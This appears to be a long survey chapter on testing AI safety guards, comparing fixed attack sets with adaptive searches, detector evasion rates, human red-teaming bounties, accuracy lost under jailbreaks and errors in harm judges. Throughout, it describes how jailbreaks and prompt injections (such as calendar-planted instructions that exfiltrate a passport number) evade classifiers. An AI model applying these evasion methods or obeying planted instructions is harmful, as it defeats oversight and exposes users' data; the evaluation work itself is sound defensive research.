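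Training a classifier against one family of attacks may not protect it from another. Li, Akil and Bertino trained malware detectors to withstand an attack that rewrites program files, and the attack's success rate fell from 13% to between 3% and 5%. The same detectors still failed every time against PGD, a gradient attack that researchers use on images.

A guard's average evasion rate across attack families depends on how many variants of each family the tester includes. Suppose the rate is 0% for one family and 60% for another. A set with nine variants of the first and one of the second gives an average of 6%, and the reverse gives 54%, but an attacker would use only the second family. The tester chooses this mix of variants, just as they choose the share of attacks in the test set, which affects F1.

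### What a fixed set can establish

A fixed set of attacks proves that a guard has a weakness if even one altered attack passes the guard and still works. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, use fixed attacks on whole models as a minimum standard. Failing it shows that a model lacks defenses that other developers already use, but a model can pass and still be insecure.

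Fixed sets are also useful for detecting regressions, because the developer can compare the old and new versions of a guard attack by attack. Suppose an update lets through 12 attacks that the old version caught and catches 3 that the old version missed. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the update probably made the guard worse on attacks of this kind. The developer should rerun every family of attacks, since a patch for one can weaken the guard against others, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues changed MTK's reference prompts.

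A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once developers train on it, because a guard can then detect those attacks without being more robust to similar ones. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks private partly for this reason. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used because they expected companies to have blocked the published wording.

A comparison between guards is valid for the attacks in the set, but other attacks may give a different ranking. How the attacks are written also matters. In *Nudge the Judge*, Luo, Ji and colleagues (2026) tailored attacks to individual applications that rely on Jev. On average, the rate at which these attacks changed the applications' decisions was 50.4 percentage points higher than that of the best rival method.

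Results also depend on who picks the attacks. Timm and colleagues built attacks from 67 techniques, which allow more than 100 million combinations. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert. They called a combination universal if it worked for more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject area. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the expert's 500. No combination in either set was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

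A fixed set of attacks cannot show that a guard is robust. It contains only some of the alterations an attacker could make, so the error it reveals is a lower bound on the robust error, apart from sampling error. Adding more attacks can raise this bound, but even a perfect score does not show how many attacks outside the set would succeed. In 10,240 paired tests, *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found that common prompt injections changed none of Jev's correct answers, but that a search guided by Jev's probabilities found short additions that changed some.

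## Testing guards with attackers who adapt

A search like the one in *FlipJev* can find errors that a fixed list misses, but an attack success rate of zero could mean either that the guard is robust or that the search was poor. Researchers who tested defenses for image classifiers often concluded that a defense was robust when their search had been poor.

### Image defenses that only looked robust

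By 2017, some researchers were trying to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly, which is close to a guard's job. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors. One was a network for handwritten digits with an eleventh class for altered images. It caught 98.5% of the altered digits in the test set, but the attack that produced them had targeted an ordinary network with ten classes. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the eleven-class network, it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

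None of the ten detectors stopped an attack aimed at it. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The results also depended on the quantity the attack tried to minimize, and the most obvious choice often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains why attacks often fail against weak defenses. Attacks such as PGD use the gradient to choose how to change the image. If a defense rounds each pixel value before the image reaches the classifier, a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier's errors still exist, and an attacker can find them by leaving out the rounding step when calculating the gradient. If a defense alters the image at random, the attacker can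 average the gradient over many random alterations.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all said to be robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine hid their gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Madry's adversarial training did not hide gradients, and its claimed robustness held up.

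An attacker with more information or more freedom can do at least as well as one with less. If a test shows the opposite, the search has missed attacks that exist. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of this kind:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to gradients works better than one with full access.
- Random changes find errors that the gradient attack misses.
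- Larger changes don't raise the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% even with no limit on the size of the change.

Similar checks work for text. For example, a search that uses a guard's scores should do at least as well as one that uses only its decisions. In the small search by Li and colleagues, the decisions-only version did better with GPT-6 Astra, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

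Most developers of image defenses soon began to run adaptive attacks themselves, but these attacks often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, although almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without considering how their own defense differed. Others had optimized a quantity that did not correspond to a successful attack, so even a perfect search could have failed to find one.

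The attacks that worked used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones that had failed. But no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a tester must design the attack for each defense and cannot automate this step.

Developers of text guards still test them with reused attacks. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that asks a language model to rate how harmful and how harmless a request is, then combines the two ratings. The guard blocked every prompt from an adaptive attack that searches for endings the guard will approve. That attack adjusts to the guard, but it and the paper's other adaptive attacks come from earlier work. A more convincing test would add an attack designed for this guard, such as one that targets both ratings at once.

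### A search loop for text

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the lessons from images to defenses for language models. They describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by trying it on the defended system and measuring how close it came to the goal.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
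4. Update the pool of candidates or the method of proposing them, and start again.

The loop takes four forms, which differ mainly in how they produce proposals. Gradient methods use a model's weights to choose replacement tokens, but Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for high scores. Search methods keep a pool of attacks and have a language model rewrite the best ones. People can also write and revise attacks by hand, and Nasr and colleagues held a competition for this with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

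Language models can now do part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the attacking model received the section of each defense's paper that explains how the defense works. This knowledge helped against MELON, which runs the guarded model a second time on a harmless dummy task and checks whether it takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the guarded model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge.

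### Twelve defenses and four detectors

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, including instructions added to the prompt, models fine-tuned to resist attacks, and separate detectors. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The experiments used different tasks and forms of attack, so the rates aren't comparable across all the defenses.

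The four detectors do share a test. Nasr and colleagues placed each one in a system that uses tools such as email and a calendar, and planted instructions in the data that the tools returned. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. An attack succeeded if the guarded model carried out the attacker's task. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and received the detector's decision and confidence score each time. The fixed attack was a template that comes with the benchmark. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model:

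| Detector | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PromptGuard raised the median number of attempts from 13 to 21, which is little protection against an automated search. Both medians cover only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

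A tester who used only the fixed attack would have found no successes against PIGuard. PIGuard also resisted the search better than the other detectors, but the system completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it than without it. Some of its resistance may therefore come from a tendency to flag harmless text. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would resist as well at an acceptable false-positive rate. But frequent false alarms don't guarantee robustness. Protect AI's detector reduced the number of completed tasks just as much, and the search still succeeded against it in 90% of scenarios.

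The fixed attack is even less informative when the guarded model already resists it. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so any detector would have looked perfect. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios, both without a detector and with PromptGuard in front of it.

### Attacks that automated searches miss

These success rates are still lower bounds. Nasr and colleagues compared the automated search with the human participants on 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

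This comparison favors the people, because a scenario counted as a success for them if any of the many participants broke it, whereas the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search did better than the other two people. A fairer conclusion is that the search performs about as well as a dedicated individual but misses attacks that a large group finds.

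Google has also found signs of weak searches in its own tests. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses for Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks, 24 combinations in all. They developed each attack once against the undefended model and once against the defended one, then tested both versions on the defended model. The attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well in 16 combinations and worse in the other eight.

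An attacker who knows about a defense can always ignore that knowledge, so the eight reversals mean that the adaptive search missed attacks that worked. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defenses gave the search a misleading signal, much as the image defenses hid their gradients. In each combination, the more successful of the two attacks gives a lower bound on the defended model's vulnerability.

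### Why training on known attacks does not carry over

Developers often respond to a successful attack by adding it to the training data. This usually works against the same attack, as Sangfor found when it retrained its guard on each new threat, but much less well against an attacker who searches for a new attack after the retraining.

Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had fine-tuned to ignore prompt injections. A fixed attack succeeded in 35% of scenarios against the original model and 5% against the fine-tuned one. An adaptive search succeeded in 100% of scenarios against the original and 96% against the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning made successful attacks somewhat harder to find, raising the median number of attempts from 14 to 37.

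A fixed list contains attacks that worked on an earlier system. A new system trained on the list learns to resist those attacks, but the attacker then searches for the new system's errors, which may be different. Madry's adversarial training avoids this by searching for new attacks on the current weights at every training step. In image research, only this kind of training has made classifiers meaningfully more robust, and only to the types of change that the training search could make. For text, the searches are slower and the possible changes are far more varied.

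Results on old attacks can be misleading, as Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 show. Shi and colleagues automatically generated thousands of successful prompt injections and fine-tuned the model to ignore such instructions. They then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though these prompts involved tools that the fine-tuning had not covered.

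New searches against Gemini 2.5 gave different results. In one scenario, the attacker plants instructions in a calendar event to make the model reveal the user's passport number. The most successful search worked on 94.6% of the test conversations, compared with 100% against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues write that without these searches they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

The training did make some attacks less successful. In a similar scenario with email, a tool that the training covered, the highest attack success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of a search that adds random tokens to the planted instructions fell from 98.6% to zero. The model had apparently learned to resist that kind of text, even with an unfamiliar tool, but not the fluent instructions that another search produced.

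### Anthropic's red-teaming programs

Anthropic has published the most extensive tests of classifiers by human attackers. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model with an input classifier and an output classifier.

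About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. However, this version of the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which made it unusable in a product.

A later, more practical version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of held-out jailbreaks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The participants, who could adapt their attacks, tested only the earlier, impractical version.

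Sharma and colleagues also re-sent a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards. The success rate was 14% for the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. This suggests that the input classifier provided most of the protection, but the participants had written their prompts for a system with both classifiers, and an attacker who faced only the input classifier would have searched for different prompts.

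The total number of hours is also less impressive than it sounds, because each active participant spent only about 26 hours on average. An attack that takes one person 100 hours to develop could go undiscovered in a program like this, however many people join.

One such attack turned up in the next round of tests, when Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in January 2026. The first had separate input and output classifiers, as before. The other three also read the model's reply, which an input-only guard cannot do. Participants had eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of them.

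| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by red-teamers | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads input and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier followed by a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

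The last system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in it during about 1,736 hours of attempts, which took them 30 hours. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the first system let attackers get answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, and these took an average of 27 hours each. One attack on the second system did the same, after 100 hours of work.

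The second system has less than half the first one's rate of vulnerabilities, but both counts are small. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a constant rate, a count of 13 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an expected count from 6.9 to 22.2. A count of 2 is compatible with an expected count from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives these ranges:

first system: 6.9/695,000 to 22.2/695,000, or 1.0 to 3.2 per 100,000

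second system: 0.24/226,000 to 7.2/226,000, or 0.1 to 3.2 per 100,000.

Almost all of the first system's range lies within the second's. Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive, because the second system would do at least this well about 25% of the time even if the two were equally vulnerable.

Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A result this much better than the first system's would occur by chance only about 4.5% of the time, so the newer designs are probably more robust. But Anthropic also changed the guarded models between tests, and changed the prizes and half the questions for the last two systems.

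Queries are also a questionable unit of effort. The 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours average nearly two per minute, so it is likely that many participants used scripts. A script that sends thousands of similar prompts lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per query without making the system more robust.

The competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows how misleading such rates can be. For five of the six models in one challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with the guard and 9.3% without it. Adding a guard should not make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how often they resubmitted attacks that already worked. Participants had a reason to resubmit because shorter attacks earned more points.

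The results for Anthropic's third system also depended on who attacked it. No participant in the prize program found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### How realistic are these attackers?

Some of these tests arguably gave attackers unrealistic advantages. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and let their search use the detectors' confidence scores. Real attackers often learn only that a guard has blocked them, and an operator can limit their attempts or close their accounts. Google's tests also left out rate limits and monitoring.

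Security researchers usually assume on purpose that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of resources, because they want to measure the strength of the defense and not the attacker's current handicaps. Good encryption withstands such an attacker because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense falls short of this standard if an attacker can break it in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

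Their own results also weaken the objection. The median successful search took between 21 and 46 attempts against the four detectors, so an attacker does not need an unlimited budget. Model Armor is proprietary, but an attacker can run the other three detectors privately and read their scores. Participants in the competition received no scores and did not know whether a defense was in place, yet as a group they succeeded in every scenario.

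The objection is stronger for a guard that attackers can reach only through a company's service. Suppose the company closes an account after five blocked inputs. An attacker who succeeds on the 21st attempt would first lose four accounts. This could deter a casual user, but probably not someone who can open accounts cheaply. It also would not stop an attacker who rehearses on a similar public guard and submits only the final version of the attack.

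Testers can deal with the disagreement by reporting results for several kinds of attacker. If they gave the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with and without access to scores, an operator could find the case closest to its own service. The formula for repeated attempts cannot replace these measurements, because each attempt in an adaptive search builds on the previous ones.

### How much a successful attack costs

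Some testers now report how much effort it takes to break a system. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model for certain kinds of harmful request as they did for another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours for a universal jailbreak. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

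More recent models still take hours rather than weeks to break. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. All these times measure attacks on whole systems, which may include several safeguards besides an input guard.

The time an attacker needs varies with the request and the developer. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, reports about ten minutes for requests that companies have made less effort to block, and 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different providers. A single time reported for a system can therefore be much longer than an attacker needs on another subject.

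Measuring the effort an attack takes can show progress that the success rate doesn't. MetaSecAlign's training barely changed the final success rate, but it nearly tripled the median number of attempts. Measuring effort can also show a lack of progress. The most successful search against Gemini 2.5 in the calendar scenario used 2,160 queries, half as many as the same search used against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful attack on the Flash version of Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 to develop.

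A tester also has to say whose effort the figure measures. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend 30 hours on it, but anyone who receives a copy can use it in seconds until the developer blocks it. The average time among successful attackers leaves out everyone who gave up, so it understates the effort a typical attacker would need. The shortest time is more relevant if attackers share what they find.

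Better tools can also reduce the effort an attack takes, even if the guard stays the same. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Earlier measurements of human effort may overstate the effort an attack takes with such a tool, so developers need to repeat these measurements as attack methods improve.

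## Measuring the guard together with the model it protects

An input that gets past the guard does harm only if the guarded model gives the attacker a useful answer. A guard's miss rate and recall therefore don't measure how much harm it lets through or prevents.

### From a missed input to a useful answer

For one attempt with a given attack, the probability of success is the product of three factors:

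P(success) = P(evades the guard) × P(model complies, given evasion) × P(answer is useful, given compliance).

"Evades" here means only that the guard lets the input through. Suppose an attacker disguises a request so heavily that the guard passes 90% of the attempts. The model complies with half of the attempts that get through, and 40% of the resulting answers are useful to the attacker. The attack succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, but a test of the guard alone would show a miss rate of 90%.

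The formula works only if all three factors come from the same attack and the tester measures each one on the attempts that got through the previous step. Suppose a second attack only rewords the request slightly. The guard passes 10% of these attempts, the model complies with 60% of those, and 90% of the answers are useful, so the attack succeeds 5.4% of the time. A tester who multiplied the highest figure for each factor from either attack would get 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.49, although each attack succeeds less than 20% of the time. This result is too high because it ignores that the disguise that gets a request past the guard also confuses the model.

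Jailbreaks that get past a guard can also make the model less accurate. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's deployed biology classifier, which reads the model's reply as well as the input. Complex ciphers got past the classifier in 52% to 92% of attempts but reduced the model's accuracy on test questions by about a third. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got past it, including some that hardly affected accuracy.

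Anthropic considers usefulness to attackers in its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, "informational", even if it reliably gets past the classifiers. But usefulness can be disputed. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, saying that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Both sides had an interest in the verdict, so it helps to agree on a standard before the test.

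### Filters and attacks that ignore them

Most published success rates for jailbreaks come from tests of a model without a filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten published attacks on seven models with filters added. The filters were Llama Guard, PromptGuard, InjecGuard, GradSafe, OpenAI's moderation service and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted to act as a detector. All except GradSafe checked both the input and the model's reply.

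The test set contained 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. These are the results for nine of the attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak. Without a filter, an attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged that the answer met the harmful goal.

| Attack | Method | Success without a filter | Llama Guard misses input | Llama Guard misses input and reply | o3 misses input and reply |
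|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Template with an optimized suffix | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm | 88% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| TAP | Attacking model searches a tree of prompts | 88% | 16% | 10% | 1% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and nests it in another task | 85% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| PAIR | Attacking model revises one prompt repeatedly | 73% | 18% | 8% | 6% |
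| DrAttack | Splits the request into parts | 64% | 41% | 26% | 3% |
| DeepInception | Nests the request in layers of fiction | 62% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | Trained model writes a suffix | 49% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| CodeChameleon | Turns the request into a coding task | 12% | 65% | 45% | 0% |

The tenth attack, Crescendo, spreads a request over several turns of conversation. It succeeded against GPT-4o 43% of the time without a filter, but Llama Guard missed only 4% of the attempts.

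The last two columns include attempts that the model refused, so they give upper limits on an attack's success rate against the whole system rather than the rate itself. With Llama Guard in place, TAP can succeed at most 10% of the time, compared with 88% without a filter. Llama Guard misses 45% of CodeChameleon attempts, but the attack can succeed at most 12% of the time because that is its success rate without a filter.

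Most developers of these attacks were trying to fool a model, not a filter. The Adaptive attack almost always worked on Vicuna, but Llama Guard caught it every time. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. That conclusion is fair for published attacks, but the searches by Nasr and colleagues showed that it doesn't extend to attackers who adapt to the filter.

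In Xin and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard caught nearly every attack but also flagged every benign prompt, so its high detection rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. *PromptShield* found far fewer false alarms from the same guard, so the two studies probably used it differently. PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and Xin and colleagues may have counted both as flags.

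On requests without a jailbreak, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.95 and o3 had 0.93, but o3 missed fewer of the attacks. This is partly because o3 flags more prompts in general. On benign prompts, which included questions about the history of bomb technology, its false-positive rate was 14%, compared with 6% for Llama Guard.

### Who stopped the attack

A system's refusal can come from either the guard or the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. This is easy for a tester who runs the system, because a guard that blocks an input returns a fixed message instead of the model's reply.

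In one experiment, they put Llama Guard 3 in front of two models and sent each the same 100 harmful requests in plain text:

| Guarded model | Requests blocked by the guard | Harmful answers without the guard | Harmful answers with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 5 | 5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 81 | 45 | 9 |

The guard blocked the same number of requests in both systems. It prevented 36 harmful answers from Pixtral but made no difference to the number from InternVL3, which refused nearly all the requests even without the guard. The guard produced 84% of the refusals in the InternVL3 system, but crediting it with those refusals would greatly exaggerate its value. The guard's benefit is the difference between the last two columns.

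The InternVL3 result also shows why a tester can't reliably estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the guard's miss rate by the model's compliance rate on all requests. The guard missed 19% of requests, and the model alone gave harmful answers to 5%. Multiplying these gives about 1%, but the measured rate was 5%, because the model gave harmful answers to 5 of the 19 requests that the guard passed (26%). Five answers are a small sample, but the guard and the model seem to have failed on many of the same requests. With Pixtral, the same multiplication gives 8.6%, close to the measured 9%.

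What the guard can read also affects how much credit it gets. Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of the same two models:

| What WildGuard read | Blocked by the guard, out of 100 | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
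| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can cause the first result by sending the request as a picture. Pixtral gave 60 harmful answers to such pictures without a guard and 59 with WildGuard. A guard that could read images reduced the number to 2.

The third result can occur only in a test, because a deployed guard never receives the original request. Benchmarks store that request, and the testing software may pass it to the guard by mistake. When given the original request, WildGuard appeared to reduce attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points. The reduction was only 9 to 20 points when it was given what the attacker had sent.

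The same mistake can inflate results for other defenses. ECSO has the model check its own answer and, if the answer looks harmful, write a new one without seeing the image. In the faulty test, the model wrote its new answer to the original request, which it could easily recognize as harmful. When Zhang and colleagues gave ECSO only the disguised request, its largest apparent benefit fell from 63 points to 3. They found that several other testing programs made this mistake easy to make, but they found no other published result that it had inflated.

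Outsiders often can't separate the guard's refusals from the model's. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with the TAP attack, with access only to their replies. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the attempts and Fable 5 answered 56%, and about 10% of the answers from each were harmful. The difference in success rates therefore came mainly from how often each system answered, but the test can't show whether a classifier or the model itself refused the other attempts.

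### Ability lost to evasion

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much ability a model loses under two attacks that split a request into pieces and have the model disguise its reply. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% with the first attack and 49% with the second. The score under the first attack was only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

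The large difference between the two attacks worried the researchers. They warn that attackers can probably develop new methods that get past the safeguards and preserve more of the model's ability.

Later results support that warning. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions, trying ten ways of prompting the model and keeping the best result for each jailbreak. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy under the jailbreaks, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort. Nineteen of the jailbreaks use ciphers, which more capable models are better at decoding.

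The strongest attack in the study was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets a request past a classifier. It evaded Anthropic's classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The evasion rates come from only 25 harmful prompts. They include every exchange the classifier didn't block, which could include some that the model refused, so they are not success rates for the whole attack.

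*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reached a different conclusion about more capable models. It reports losses of up to 91%, and larger versions of Llama 3.1 did not lose less than smaller ones. The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. The largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the question, and a capable model can't recover details removed by the rewriting. Most of the attacks Zhu and colleagues used keep the question intact or encode it in a way the model can reverse.

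Both studies measured accuracy on questions with known answers, not on harmful tasks, and a fall in that accuracy is only a rough guide to how useful a harmful answer would be. Performance may fall more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance on a task with many steps by an average of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that evasion makes answers useless unless they have tested the particular attack, model and task.

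### Mistakes in judging harm

Tests like these often produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a classifier or language model judge which ones are harmful. Write s for the true success rate, t for the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes, and f for the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. Then

reported success rate = s × t + (1 − s) × f.

Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 examples. The judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes, so t is 0.764 and f is 0.023. With this judge, an attack that succeeds 50% of the time has a measured success rate of 39%, and one that succeeds 1% of the time has a measured rate of 3%. The judge overstates success rates below about 9% and understates those above. A guard that cut the true rate from 50% to 1%, a fiftyfold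 reduction, would appear to cut it only thirteenfold.

Different judges can give very different results for the same answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers, about 45% of which people had labeled harmful. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
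|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger or better-prompted models may do better.

Gao suggests correcting for false positives by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But precision depends on how many of the answers are harmful, just as a guard's precision depends on the share of attacks. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers. If only 5% of answers were harmful, it would report a success rate of 20%, and the correction would lower this only to 17%. A better correction solves the formula above for s:

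s = (reported success rate − f) / (t − f).

This gives the correct 5%, provided that t and f are the same for the new answers as for the labeled ones.

Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 outputs that a HarmBench judge had marked as harmful. Only 3 met their stricter standard, which required the harm to be actionable. If the same proportion held throughout a test, a reported attack success rate of 20% would fall to 1.5%. But with only 40 outputs, the true proportion could be from about 2% to 20%. The researchers also checked only outputs marked as harmful, so they could not find harmful ones that the judge had missed. Because of these doubts, they interpret their detectors' recall as the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harm prevented.

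Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success inflates the success rate, as it did in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) used 330 answers that weren't refusals, of which people had labeled 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge that checked only for refusals would report a success rate of 100% instead of 22%. JADES, the most accurate of the six judges that Mu tested, splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes.

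A judge can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal. When Gao added a sentence of refusal before harmful answers, the three general-purpose models changed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. A judge could therefore miss a successful attack that makes the guarded model apologize before it complies.

Having several judges review the apparent successes removes many false positives. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five language models agreed that the answer was harmful. Depending on the attack and the target, the panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes that a first judge had reported. The five judges individually rated between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same 6,840 answers as harmful. The panel reviewed only answers that the first judge had flagged, so it could lower the success rate but not add successes that the first judge had missed.

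Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. Comparisons of one model under two conditions may be more reliable. When Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same answers, the success rates differed by a factor of two to four, but all four agreed on which condition was safer.
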